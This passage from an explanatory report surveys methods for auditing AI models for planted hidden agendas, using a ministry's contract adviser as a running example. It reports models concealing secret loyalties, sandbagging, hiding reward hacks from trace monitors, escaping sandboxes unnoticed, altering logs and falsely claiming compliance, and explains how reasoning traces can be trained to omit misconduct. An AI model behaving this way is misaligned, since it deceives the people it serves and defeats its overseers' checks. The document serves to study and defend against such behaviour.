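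The investigating agent converses with a model, keeps notes on its hypotheses and finishes with up to ten guesses. An AI judge counts the run as a success if any of the ten matches the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model for each set of tools, or 896 times per set. (They later found a fault in the training data that made some of the models write invented replies from the user, so they retrained those models and reran the experiments.)

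The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. It easily found behaviours that appeared in nearly every response, such as flattery, but often failed to provoke those that depended on the topic or the user, including the loyalty to Russia. It succeeded in 58.0% of runs with the best tool. The most effective tools used a second AI model to write many varied prompts, ran the test model on all of them and gave the agent the results.

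Some of these tools revealed agendas without a confession. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everybody else. The investigator rarely discovered this in ordinary conversation, because it had no reason to pose as an Anthropic employee. One of the tools made the model write the user's messages too. The model had learned from conversations with Anthropic staff, so it wrote users who introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers. The investigator noticed this, compared how the model treated staff from different companies and found the favouritism. With this tool, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on a version of the model trained on documents and 14 of 16 on a version trained on demonstrations.

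Lamerton and Roger also had their models write the user's side, but learned nothing from this until they knew the principal. Their result may differ from AuditBench's because they scored prewritten prompts on whether the output revealed the loyalty, while the AuditBench investigator could follow up on strange details. The ministry could try something similar by having the adviser write imaginary tenders. If one supplier's name appeared far more often than its market share would explain, the ministry would know which name to swap in a paired-case test. However, an ordinary chat window may not let the model write the user's messages, so the ministry might have to negotiate for that access.

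The investigator's success varied widely by type of model. Averaged across all the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents with the weaker training against confession, but in 22.2% on models trained on demonstrations with the stronger training. On this second group, the investigator did worse with nine of the twelve tools than with ordinary conversation, and no tool raised its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. The contractor's adviser would be closest to this group, the hardest to investigate, since the contractor would train it on demonstrations and has strong reason to suppress confessions.

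The definition of success is also generous. A real auditor has no judge to say which of the ten guesses is right, and the same procedure would presumably produce guesses about an honest adviser too. The ministry would get a list of up to ten suspicions and have to test each one. The planted behaviours may also have been unusually easy to find, because the researchers instilled each one in a separate, narrow round of fine-tuning. On the other hand, the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, and a more capable one might do better.

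### When the auditor has the evidence and misses it

A tool that produces good evidence does not necessarily make an investigation more successful. Sheshadri and colleagues gave a judge each tool's output and asked whether it pointed to the hidden behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but barely helped the investigator, or even made it less successful. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three explanations.

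One tool removed the chat formatting and let the model continue a piece of text, which can reveal what was in its training data. In two thirds of the runs where this tool was available, the investigator never used it. A version in which a second model wrote the prompts automatically did much better. With that version, the investigator found one model's bias against AI regulation in 15 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 using ordinary conversation.

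Other tools distracted the investigators. Those that read summaries from Petri, the auditing agent that Lamerton and Roger also used, questioned the model themselves only about a third as often. Half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself, which had nothing to do with most of the planted behaviours. Another tool adjusted the model's activations to make it more honest, but the model then often admitted to faults it did not have. On the easiest group of models, Petri's summaries lowered the success rate by 5 percentage points and the honesty tool by 11.

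The investigator could also see the relevant evidence and draw the wrong conclusion, since it is easier to check whether evidence fits a suspicion than to think of the right suspicion. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. A tool that reads activations pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never checked for cheating. When Petri's summaries described a model's growing enthusiasm during a conversation, investigators mistook it for flattery.

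The ministry has an advantage because it knows what a corrupt adviser would probably want. A procurement officer who sees the same supplier's name recurring in the adviser's imaginary tenders may see why it matters sooner than a general-purpose investigator would. But the officer has to see the raw outputs. In Treutlein and colleagues' audit, a report summarising thousands of conversations omitted the examples that exposed two of the saboteurs.

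### Training a model to be candid

Another approach is to train the model to answer honestly when an auditor questions it. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) did this in *Spilling the Beans* with a technique they call self-report fine-tuning. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations that had nothing to do with secret goals. The model answered a school-level question in each one, correctly in half of them, and then said truthfully whether its answer was right.

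They then gave the model longer tasks with a hidden objective, and instructed it to keep that objective strictly confidential. As a travel assistant, for example, it had to book flights only on American Airlines, although they were far more expensive. As a tutor, it had to get the user's email address. When the interrogators asked afterwards whether it had goals beyond helping the user, the original GPT-4.1 always denied it, while the retrained model almost always admitted it.

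The researchers summarise the results with the F1 score. If P is the share of admissions that are true and R is the share of hidden objectives that the model admits, then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The score is 1 if the model admits every hidden objective and makes no false admissions. The retrained model scored 0.98 on average and the original scored 0. When it had no hidden objective, the retrained model falsely admitted to one in at most 1% of cases. Under further questioning, it disclosed 28% to 100% of the details of its objective, depending on the task, while the original disclosed none. In three of the four tasks, the retrained model disclosed about as much when the researchers also gave it an innocent cover story.

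The model's answers depended on how the questions were worded. It was less likely to admit to causing harm than to having a hidden goal, partly because some of the objectives, such as booking expensive flights, were undesirable without being obviously harmful. An adviser that favors a decent bid over a slightly better one might likewise deny doing harm, so an auditor should instead ask it whether it has goals beyond applying the published criteria.

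These results don't show that the method would work on the contract adviser. The hidden objectives were instructions in the system prompt, so the model only had to repeat text it could still read. The contractor trained the adviser's preference into its weights, and the adviser may be unable to put it into words. Li and colleagues acknowledge both differences. They also found that the retrained model's compliance with system prompts fell from 72% to 61% when those prompts conflicted with a user's request. The model may therefore have revealed its objectives partly because it was worse at obeying the instruction to keep quiet, though the researchers doubt that this was the main cause.

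The technique also makes models answer more factual questions incorrectly. In a 2026 follow-up, Chaurasia, Tan and Li found that a model trained with the original recipe gave wrong answers to 43% of factual questions that GPT-4.1 had answered correctly, and one trained with their own version did so for 48%. Training the model to admit mistakes it already made on its own reduced this to 11%, but the resulting honesty carried over much less to hidden objectives. An auditor could use the original recipe on a copy of the adviser and discard the copy after questioning it, but the copy would be too unreliable to rank bids.

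The best evidence on a hidden objective that researchers trained into a model comes from Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*. They used a version of Llama 3.3 that had learned to exploit supposed quirks in the system that scored its answers during training. For example, it mentioned countries' populations in brackets where they were irrelevant. It had also learned to deny doing this, and it never admitted it when the researchers asked it to review its own responses.

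Dietz and colleagues added a small set of weights that switches on after the model has answered and makes it review the answer as an "honest persona". They trained these weights on reviews of an ordinary Llama 3.3's responses. The reviews covered many kinds of misconduct, including gaming the way a task is scored, but none of the examples contained the planted quirks. The persona flagged 96.6% of the responses that showed a quirk and correctly cleared 95.3% of those that did not. Another version, trained on the test model's own responses and without any examples of gaming, was equally accurate overall. An ordinary Llama 3.3, which could read the responses but had not learned the quirks, flagged only 46.1% and cleared 98.3%. (Introspection adapters, a related method, also add weights to make a model describe what it has learned.)

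This is strong evidence that a model can retain knowledge it has learned to deny, and that training can get the model to reveal it. The persona sometimes explained that the scoring system favoured a particular quirk, and it often listed several quirks when asked about itself without being given a response to review. But it also named a fictional Oxford study, which suggests that it was recalling documents about the quirks. A model trained only on altered rankings would have no such text to recall. The researchers tested one concealed behaviour, trained each configuration once, and have not shown that the method works on a secret loyalty.

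Even at this accuracy, false alarms would be common if the agenda rarely activated. If it affected 1% of the adviser's rankings, 300 reviews would produce about 3 true alarms and 14 false ones. But each review includes a specific reason, so the ministry could follow up all 17 alarms with paired-case tests with fairly little work.

OpenAI has tried a similar idea on a more capable model. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training models to report when they break instructions or take unintended shortcuts. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, GPT-5 performed its usual training tasks, and in a quarter of cases the researchers also trained it on a separate report on whether it had complied with OpenAI's policy. GPT-5 already confessed fairly well without this training, and nobody had taught it to conceal anything. The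 method may be useful for catching ordinary misconduct, but the experiment gives little evidence about whether it would work on a model whose developer wants it to stay silent.

### Who would do the training

In the ministry's case, the suspect is the contractor that develops the adviser. If the ministry asks the contractor to train the adviser for candour, the contractor can teach it to admit arithmetic mistakes but keep denying that it favours anyone. This might be worse than no candour training, because officials who saw the adviser admit its mistakes would trust its denials of favouritism.

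An independent laboratory could do the training if the contractor handed over the weights. Dietz and colleagues' method requires the weights because it adds new ones to the model. Self-report fine-tuning needs less access. Li and colleagues did it without GPT-4.1's weights by sending their examples to OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which gave them a retrained model to question. The ministry could require a similar service in the contract. But the contractor would run the service and could secretly train a clean model instead, so the ministry would need a way to verify that the retrained model was made from the adviser it uses every day.

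The contractor could also prepare its adviser for these methods, since they are public. It could apply them in private and keep only a version that still denied having a hidden agenda. Neither Li's nor Dietz's experiments tested a model whose maker had prepared it for the method being used. An independent laboratory with the model's weights could make such preparation harder by choosing its own training examples and keeping them secret.

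## Reading the model's written reasoning

The ministry could also read the reasoning the adviser writes before settling on a ranking. The ministry doesn't have to ask about hidden goals, so the adviser doesn't need to have learned to describe its preference, and the tender doesn't need to contain any sign of an audit.

A language model passes each fragment of text through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can perform in sequence before producing the next fragment. It can carry out a longer calculation by writing down intermediate results and reading them back as input. On a hard enough task, the reasoning trace therefore serves as working memory. A justification written afterwards does not serve this purpose, because the model already has its answer.

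*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several leading AI companies and institutes, argues that a model's reasoning traces can reveal an intention to misbehave, though imperfectly, and that this opportunity may be fragile. Early experiments were encouraging. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a Google DeepMind study in which models had to solve a difficult question in one science while making their reasoning appear to be about another. Two Gemini models failed to fool the AI monitor reading their traces, and METR found that Claude and GPT models also struggled to evade monitors.

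Researchers at OpenAI reported in *CoT Monitoring* (2025) that GPT-4o could read the written reasoning of a stronger model, o3-mini, and catch it cheating on programming tasks. This could be far more effective than checking only the model's actions and outputs. *Monitoring Monitorability* reached a similar conclusion with a broader set of tests, and found that longer reasoning typically revealed more.

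A trace can expose a hidden agenda in this way only if the agenda needs written reasoning and training has not shaped what the text shows. The simplest version of the contract adviser probably doesn't need written reasoning to recognise a supplier's name, notice that the contest is close and give a menu plan 23 points instead of 20. An adviser with the broader goal of making the supplier prosper would have more to work out, such as whether journalists are watching a tender and which rival to mark down. Traces are therefore more promising for detecting broad agendas, which is useful because searches for a fixed link between input and output may miss them.

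An auditor can test the first condition by making the adviser answer without writing a trace. Suppose the adviser normally selects a bid 58% of the time under the suspected supplier's name and 50% under another name. If the 8-point gap remains without the trace, the preference doesn't depend on the trace and may never appear there. If the gap vanishes, the written reasoning contributes to the favouritism and is worth reading closely. With 1,000 cases in each of the four arms, the standard error of the difference between the two gaps is about 3.1 points, small enough to distinguish a gap of 8 from a gap of zero. The contractor would have to let the auditor switch the reasoning off.

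### Grok's searches for Elon Musk's views

In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, and within days users saw it look up Elon Musk's opinions before answering contested questions. The programmer Simon Willison asked which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and demanded a one-word answer. Its displayed reasoning included the idea that Musk's stance could provide context. Grok then searched X, Musk's social network, for his posts on the subject and answered "Israel". The answer alone gave no sign of the search. The news site TechCrunch saw similar behaviour when it asked for Grok's stance on immigration.

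Willison found no instruction to consult Musk in Grok's system prompt, unlike in February 2025, when users found a planted line shielding Musk and Donald Trump. His best guess was that Grok searched for Musk's views when asked for an opinion because it had information that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI. When Willison reworded the question to ask which side "one" should support, Grok ran a wider range of searches and declined to give a one-word answer.

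xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. It said that when a user asked what Grok thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but that since it was Grok 4 by xAI, it should find out what the company or Musk had said and align itself with that. xAI changed the system prompt to require answers based on independent analysis, and ruled out relying on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

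The traces are good evidence that Grok gave one person's opinions special weight, which xAI had not told users it would do. They don't show that anyone trained Grok to do so. A model that had learned who owned its maker could write the same reasoning as one deliberately trained to defer to him. xAI's explanation that the behavior was accidental is plausible, because other models have sided with an invented company after a system prompt identified it as their maker. But xAI was explaining its own product, and outsiders could not check the explanation against the training data.

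An auditor could learn more by changing the identity in the system prompt. If the prompt said that another company had made Grok, and Grok began searching for that company's owner, this would suggest that it tends to defer to whoever owns its maker. If it kept searching for Musk, a specific preference for him would be more likely. Neither result would show whether someone had trained in the loyalty deliberately. Grok could have picked up a preference for Musk from the large amount of training text about him, and a deliberately trained loyalty could have been made to depend on Grok's usual identity.

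The most revealing part of the Grok traces was the search query, because it recorded an action. The ministry should ask for a log of every document the adviser opens and every search it runs, in addition to its reasoning. If the adviser looked up who owned each bidder before scoring menu plans, the ministry would have reason to question the scores. But Grok had to search to find Musk's current views on a particular subject. The contract adviser can recognise its favoured supplier from the name on the bid, so it may not need to search.

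Users also caught Grok because xAI displayed its reasoning and searches. Many companies publish only summaries of their models' reasoning. These summaries can make a model appear more open than it is, as happened with Claude Opus 4.8 in *Value Leakage*. If the contractor writes or filters the summaries, the ministry is reading another explanation that the contractor controls.

### How much models can work out without writing

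The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before release, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how people's ability to oversee AI was likely to change, and warned that the conditions it depends on could weaken. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

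One of those properties is the need to write. AISI gave models mathematics problems without letting them write any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only solve problems that would take such a student up to about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of difficulty, and the jump comes from a single model, so it is weak evidence of how fast the next increase will be.

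Solving a 40-minute mathematics problem is also not equivalent to 40 minutes of scheming, which might involve weighing people's motives and the risk of discovery. But the contract adviser's task is easier, since an official who wanted to favour a supplier could read the scores and decide where to add 3 points in a couple of minutes. If the ability to solve mathematics problems without written reasoning carries over to other tasks, even the earlier models could have rigged a close tender without writing down how.

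Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study by OpenAI, investigated where this ability comes from. They found that it improves as a pre-trained model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model assigns probability pᵢ to the fragment that actually comes next at each of N positions, its perplexity is

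exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely fragments. Developers try to lower perplexity because better prediction generally makes a model more capable. Losing monitorability is therefore a side effect of building stronger models, and companies can't easily avoid it. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that lower perplexity reduces monitorability and argues that all leading companies should publish how their models' perplexity relates to what they can do without written reasoning.

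Wang and colleagues also found that some changes to a model's architecture improve silent reasoning. GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which sends the same text through some of its layers repeatedly. If so, it can perform more steps in sequence before it has to write anything, so there is less reason to expect its written reasoning to include the important steps.

A model that can reason silently may still write out steps it could have skipped, because its training text and later training encourage it to. Wang and colleagues therefore call silent ability an imperfect proxy for monitorability, though they still conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent. This habit of writing out steps offers limited reassurance about a hidden agenda, because whoever planted the agenda has a reason to change the habit, and the greater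 the model's silent ability, the less that change would harm its performance.

### Control over what the trace shows

A model that needs to write out its reasoning might still leave out the part that matters. Researchers use the term "controllability" for a model's ability to follow instructions about what its reasoning trace contains. OpenAI tested this in early 2026 and found that leading models did surprisingly badly. The company considered this good news because models that do badly on this test might also be unable to disguise their reasoning from a monitor. In two families of open-weight models, controllability improved somewhat with size but fell quickly with more post-training (training after pre-training) and with longer reasoning.

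Later results are less reassuring. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which reinforces behaviour that earns a high score, can increase controllability, and so can training on text written by other models. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result, since different kinds of post-training may have different effects, but developers can't rely on further training to keep traces candid. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had stronger control over its traces than any model current in October 2026. Nobody noticed this when Google released the model, because the standard test for this ability did not yet exist.

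AISI told models to omit specified content from their reasoning, and recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they still had difficulty keeping it up when the trace ran to tens of thousands of words. These tests show what models can do when instructed, and AISI has no figures on how often models withhold reasoning in ordinary use. The ability is what matters in the contractor's case, because the contractor could train the model to omit content instead of relying on an instruction, and ranking a few bids doesn't take tens of thousands of words.

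If traces become less informative, auditors have to rely more on what the model does. AISI tested this by telling models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which limit what software can reach, while a monitor read only their actions. 凤凰网 reports that in the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model, a pre-release version tested with its safeguards off, refused in 64% of all runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of the total. A newer model, identified only by the code name DERWENT, succeeded in 32% of the attempts it carried out. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

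These tests measure whether a model can get past a monitor when asked to, which is a different problem from a planted loyalty. But they undermine the idea that the ministry could rely on the adviser's action log if its written reasoning became uninformative, and inflating a single quality score takes no complicated action.

Models may also write differently when they believe someone is reading. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, and Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told a monitor was watching. The ministry would therefore do better to read traces from ordinary tenders than from an announced audit, and to compare the length and content of the two sets.

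OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become much harder to monitor, and that its agents had tried to alter their own logs and weaken the monitoring of internal work. More encouragingly, the traces remained transparent in those incidents, and METR found no evidence that the agents had successfully tampered with their reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) still treats monitoring as a core safeguard. The institute considers it most useful where misconduct is difficult to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline in monitorability will reverse on its own.

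### Google's accidental experiment

The second condition, that training has not shaped what the text shows, is the easiest for a planter to break. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's attempts at a task. Models sometimes learn reward hacking, which means earning a high score through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task, and developers penalise this. If the grader also sees the reasoning, the model can reduce the penalty either by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

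*CoT Monitoring* showed the danger in 2025, when OpenAI researchers made a trace monitor part of a model's reward. A little of this training made agents more capable and better behaved. With too much, they kept cheating but hid their intention from the monitor.

Google later found the same problem in one of its own training runs. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. Its results appear in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng quotes.

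| What Google measured | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the number of hacks rose by 26%, as the associated features did, then the number the model openly discussed fell by about 10% and the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled. Someone who read only the traces would then have seen a modest improvement, and someone who counted suspicious words would have seen a dramatic one, even though the model was getting worse.

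Google also did a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. The model's discussion of hacks stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. But this is still one small run, and Google measures hacking by features of the solutions, which may miss some cases. Google cites the episode to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

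Google wanted fewer shortcuts, and the silence was an unwanted side effect. The contractor, who controls training, could produce that silence deliberately and check its progress in private before the ministry saw any traces. It could also influence the traces through the examples it trains on. *Sleeper Agents* had already shown that a developer can decide what a model's reasoning contains, by teaching some models to write about deceiving their trainers.

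The more traces people read, the more consistently the model must omit a planted agenda from its reasoning to keep it hidden. Suppose the agenda affects 1% of the adviser's rankings, and an official reads 300 traces and recognises the agenda whenever the text mentions it. If the traces omit the agenda for 11.2% of the affected rankings, as at the start of Google's run, the official has about a 93% chance of finding at least one mention. At 36.4%, the chance is still about 85%, so an accident on the scale of Google's would give a hidden agenda little protection. If the contractor kept training until the traces omitted the agenda for 99% of the affected rankings, the chance would fall to about 3%.

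An open mention would also be far stronger evidence than a questionable justification, since an honest adviser has little reason to write that a bid should win because of who submitted it. Reading traces takes little effort compared with having a specialist check menu plans, so the ministry should do it even though someone who planted an agenda carefully could defeat it. But clean traces should hardly reassure the ministry if the contractor had the opportunity and a motive to clean them.

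The ministry can also apply the paired-case test to the adviser's reasoning traces. As with justifications, the test can show that a trace leaves out an influence, but not that anyone trained the adviser to conceal it. Records of how the contractor graded the adviser's reasoning during training would be more informative, since they could show whether the contractor rewarded or penalised particular content.

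Training can also make traces more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards a model when its trace carries information about its own output. They measure this with mutual information. If T is the trace, Y is the output and H is uncertainty in bits, then

I(T; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | T).

Suppose two bids are equally likely to win, so that H(Y) is 1 bit. If a reader can always predict the winner from the trace, the trace carries the full bit. If the prediction is right only 90% of the time, whichever bid the reader predicts, the trace carries about 0.53 bits. The method needs no monitor and no examples labelled as misconduct, so it doesn't teach the model to satisfy a particular monitor.

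Bakker, Anwar and their colleagues tried it on three test models whose written reasoning had become less informative for different reasons. One had learned to compress its reasoning, another had learned to obscure it from a monitor, and researchers had fine-tuned the third on artificial documents. All three became easier to monitor. The second result is the most relevant to a contractor that has trained its adviser to be discreet, because it suggests that further training can undo some of the concealment.

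But a trace, like any other explanation, can predict the winner perfectly yet omit that the supplier's name decided it. An independent laboratory with the adviser's weights could still apply the method to a copy and compare the new traces with the old ones. If the supplier's identity began to appear in the new traces, the ministry would know which name to test.

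## Explanations drawn from inside the model

The contractor the ministry suspects trained the adviser to write its justifications, self-reports and reasoning traces. An auditor with the adviser's weights can instead look for evidence inside the model. Two methods from 2026 produce explanations in plain English that a procurement officer can read without special training. An introspection adapter is a small set of extra weights that makes a model describe what it learned in fine-tuning. A natural language autoencoder turns a model's activations into sentences.

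### Teaching a model to report what it has learned

It is hard to train a model to report a hidden behaviour when nobody knows what that behaviour is. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, avoided this problem by planting known behaviours. They fine-tuned hundreds of separate copies of an ordinary model, usually Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, and gave most copies a single behaviour. One copy always chose the cheapest home, one downplayed fire risks, and another introduced errors when a user asked it to correct spelling.

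They then trained one adapter to work on all the copies. They attached it to a copy, asked questions such as whether the copy had any unusual characteristics, and adjusted the adapter to make the copy more likely to describe its own behaviour. After repeating this across the whole collection, they attached the finished adapter to models not used in its training.

Let M be the original model, Δᵢ the change in weights that gives copy i its behaviour, and A the adapter. If x is a question and y is the correct description of copy i's behaviour, training looks for the A that minimises

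L(A) = −E[log p(y | x; M + Δᵢ + A)].

Here p is the probability that copy i, with the adapter attached, answers x with y, and E is the average over copies and questions. The loss is lower when the correct descriptions are more probable. Training changes only A. The same A has to produce a different answer on each copy, so it can't just memorise one answer and has to use whatever Δᵢ changed inside the model.

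The researchers added a second stage of training to reduce invented reports. They tried the adapter on copies they had held back, had an AI judge score each description's accuracy from 1 to 10, and trained the adapter to favour the accurate descriptions.

The adapter probably brings out knowledge that the models already have. On a version of Qwen3 with 14 billion weights, a very small adapter attached to a single layer did 68.9% as well as a full one, and so few weights could hardly store descriptions of many behaviours. With an adapter, the share of correct reports also rose with model size, from 37.7% at 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% at 14 billion. Without an adapter, it stayed below 10% at every size.

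These percentages are for behaviours similar to those the adapter was trained on. The 14-billion-weight model's reports were correct only about 10% of the time on the less familiar behaviours in AuditBench, the collection of 56 test models. A laboratory working for the ministry could make the adviser's behaviour more familiar by training copies of the contractor's starting model to favour invented suppliers, or bidders from a certain region, and including those copies in the adapter's training.

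The larger Llama model did much better on AuditBench. In April 2026, Shenoy and colleagues reported that an AI investigator found the planted behaviour in 59% of runs with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool, which needed only black-box access, and 44% with the best tool that reads activations. In response to direct questions, the adapter also produced at least one correct description of the planted behaviour for 50 of the 56 models.

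In that comparison, the adapter led the black-box tools by only 6 percentage points. The small margin matters to the ministry because black-box tools don't require the contractor's weights or hundreds of specially trained models.

The adapter revealed part of a hidden behaviour that inspecting the training data might have missed. Shenoy and colleagues built nine models that complied with harmful requests written in a cipher and otherwise behaved normally. The models' training examples were either harmless or encrypted. An AI summariser condensed the reports on each model into five guesses, and at least one was right in 57.8% of attempts. The reports showed that the models had stopped refusing harmful requests but did not mention the cipher.

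The researchers were not surprised, because the name of the cipher had appeared only in users' messages, which the models did not learn to write. The contract adviser learned to write rankings that include the supplier's name, so an adapter might be more likely to reveal the name than when the favouritism activates. The name is also more useful to an auditor, as Lamerton and Roger's audits showed.

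### False alarms and leading questions

Models with the adapter attached also report behaviours they do not have. The problem is worst with the original model, which has no planted behaviour but often reports behaviours from the adapter's training set. In one of the cipher tests, the summariser's first guess was that the model downplayed medical emergencies, which is a common false report.

AISI had earlier built two models that deliberately underperform in tests, which researchers call sandbagging, and ten detection methods had failed to identify them reliably. With an adapter, these models claimed some form of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of responses, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that do not sandbag. This is promising, but the details were usually wrong. The models typically described answering certain questions badly unless the user supplied a password, which was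 the pattern in the adapter's training set.

If an auditor thought there was a 50% chance that a model was sandbagging, one such report would raise the estimate to about 68%. Asking the same model more questions would measure more precisely how often it made such reports, but the auditor would still need to know how much that rate varies among models that aren't sandbagging. Shenoy and colleagues had no harmless fine-tuned version of Llama to use as a control. The ministry's laboratory could make controls by fine-tuning the same starting model on rankings that officials had checked. If the adapter made the contractor's adviser mention the supplier in 20% of answers and the controls in 1%, the difference would be strong evidence.

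An adapter's reports also depend on what its makers expected to find. When the researchers added harmless roles, such as a safety-focused medical expert, to the training set, the average rate of correct reports of harmful behaviours in AuditBench fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. They suspect that the many harmless examples biased the adapter towards harmless answers.

In August 2026, other researchers published a critique based on experiments with the released adapters. When they began a model's answer with misleading words, the model nearly always went on to misreport its behaviour. Even a neutral opening made the original model claim a behaviour it did not have, with or without the adapter, so the weakness comes partly from the model itself. An auditor can avoid the problem by letting the model write the whole answer. But if the contractor runs the questioning on its own computers, the auditor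 also has to make sure that the contractor adds nothing to the conversation.

Yes-or-no questions may be safer than open ones if the adapter's training included them. Shenoy and colleagues trained one version partly on questions about whether a model had a specified behaviour, including many where the right answer was no. That version's accuracy exceeded 90%. The ministry could ask such an adapter about each bidder, with the innocent bidders serving as controls.

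### The clean-base problem

An adapter works best if the auditor can start from a version of the model without the hidden agenda. If the contractor fine-tuned a public model, the laboratory can download that model from its publisher. But if the contractor trained the whole model, it may have planted the agenda before there was any version an auditor could use. Every copy in the adapter's training set would then share the agenda, but none of the correct answers would mention it. Training would reward the adapter for describing other behaviours and leaving this one out.

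Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two AuditBench behaviours: giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and writing code that just returns the answers a test expects. When they added the behaviours after training the adapter on a clean model, 22% and 26% of reports were correct. When the model they used to make all the training copies already had the behaviours, the figures fell to 8% and 10%. Neither model had ever reported its behaviour without an adapter.

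The researchers were surprised that the reports did not disappear, and a rate of 8% would still be useful, since an auditor could expect about eight correct descriptions in 100 answers. But the other 92 might contain several invented behaviours that recur just as often, and the auditor would have no clean version of the model to check which ones the adapter always invents. The experiment covered only two behaviours. A full adapter might do better, because the researchers used a smaller training set than usual and omitted the stage that discourages invented reports.

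An auditor is least likely to have a clean base model in the most serious secret-loyalty scenarios. An executive or a state that interferes early in the training of a leading model could affect every later version. Even a public starting model may have been tampered with. The contractor might also misstate which model its adviser was built from, though the laboratory could compare the two sets of weights to check whether the claim is plausible.

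Other methods that compare a suspect model with an earlier one also miss an agenda that both models have, because the comparison cancels it out. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes two such methods. One isolates the main direction in which fine-tuning changed the weights, and the other exaggerates the differences between the suspect model's word probabilities and those of a reference model.

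### Turning activations into sentences

An autoencoder does not need a clean base, because its training does not involve a list of known behaviours. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, started from the idea that a good description of an activation should contain enough information to rebuild it. They made three copies of a model:

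1. The target stays as it is. It processes a text, and the researchers record its activation at one layer and one point in the text.
2. The verbaliser receives that activation in place of a word and writes a description of up to about 500 fragments of text.
3. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.

If h is the original activation, z the verbaliser's description and R(z) the reconstruction, training reduces

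L = E[‖h − R(z)‖²],

the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns from its errors directly. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, since it writes several descriptions of the same activation and receives a higher reward for those that lead to better reconstructions.

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

1 − E[‖h − R(z)‖²] / E[‖h − h̄‖²],

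where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. The trained autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so a fifth to two fifths of the variation was missing from the reconstructions. A preference that matters only in close tenders would affect few activations, and training would give the verbaliser little reason to mention it.

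The formula doesn't require the description to be readable or true, so the verbaliser and reconstructor might develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both on ordinary summaries written by Claude and later penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from normal language. They found little evidence of a code, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse.

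There is also evidence that the descriptions can capture something that affects the output. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, the descriptions indicated that it planned to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed the references from a rabbit to a mouse, rebuilt the activation from the edited description, and shifted the model's activation in the direction of the change. The model then often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", though the technique succeeded only about half the time. An auditor could in principle do the same with the adviser, replacing the supplier's name in a description to see whether the ranking changed.

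Autoencoders have helped explain odd behaviour in real models. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user well before the model wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to look for and find faulty training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after the user had forbidden macros, then added a line of code stating that it had used none. The descriptions referred to misleading the grader, which the model's written output did not mention.

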